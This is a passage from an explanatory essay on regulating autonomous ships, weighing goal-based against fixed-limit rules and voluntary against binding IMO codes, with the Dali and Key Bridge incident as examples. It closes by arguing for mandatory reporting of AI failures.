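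Governments must investigate the worst casualties at sea, such as those in which people die or a ship is lost, but they need not investigate a dangerous order that a pilot refused. Bureau Veritas, a French classification society, reports that an IMO sub-committee has begun reviewing the code on casualty investigations because the investigations need to be timelier and better. The IMO's work on the MASS Code should produce data on autonomous ships, but it will not cover port software. The lack of reported AI accidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if operators had to report them.

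### Goals or fixed limits, voluntary or binding?

Regulators have to choose whether to set goals or fixed limits, and whether to make them binding. The MASS Code sets goals and is voluntary, but its planned successor could also set goals and be mandatory.

The argument for setting goals rather than fixed limits is that autonomous ships differ and are changing quickly, so a limit written for one arrangement might not suit another. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, writes that attention has moved from crewless ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. Kei is a vice-president of ABS, an American classification society that earns money from approving ships, but the point is fair. Regulators also lack the evidence to set some limits, such as how many ships one operator can safely watch.

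Detailed rules can also require or allow the wrong thing, as classification standards did with the Dali's automatic engine shutdown. But fixed limits make failures easier to identify. Because the rules set a time limit, investigators could say that the Dali's emergency power came on 25 seconds too late. If the rules had required only "ample time," investigators would have had to argue about how long that was.

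Goal-based rules also take more expertise to check. A small flag state may have nobody who can assess a neural network and may rely on a classification society, which shipowners pay and can leave for a competitor. Molloy found that many people in shipping are unfamiliar with such rules, which suggests that even well-meaning regulators will need time to learn.

The IMO started with a voluntary code so that governments can test it before making it mandatory. Mistakes in a binding code could also be slow to correct, because the IMO now updates SOLAS mainly every four years. But voluntary advice is easy to ignore. The Key Bridge's owner, for example, never used the recommended method of calculating the risk from ships. A shipowner who spends money on voluntary safeguards also has to compete with owners who don't.

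A binding duty to report failures would be easier to justify now than binding limits on design. Regulators could require reports without knowing how to build a safe AI controller, and the reports would help them write the mandatory code. Reporting would place some burden on operators, who might also fear blame, but confidentiality could reduce that fear.
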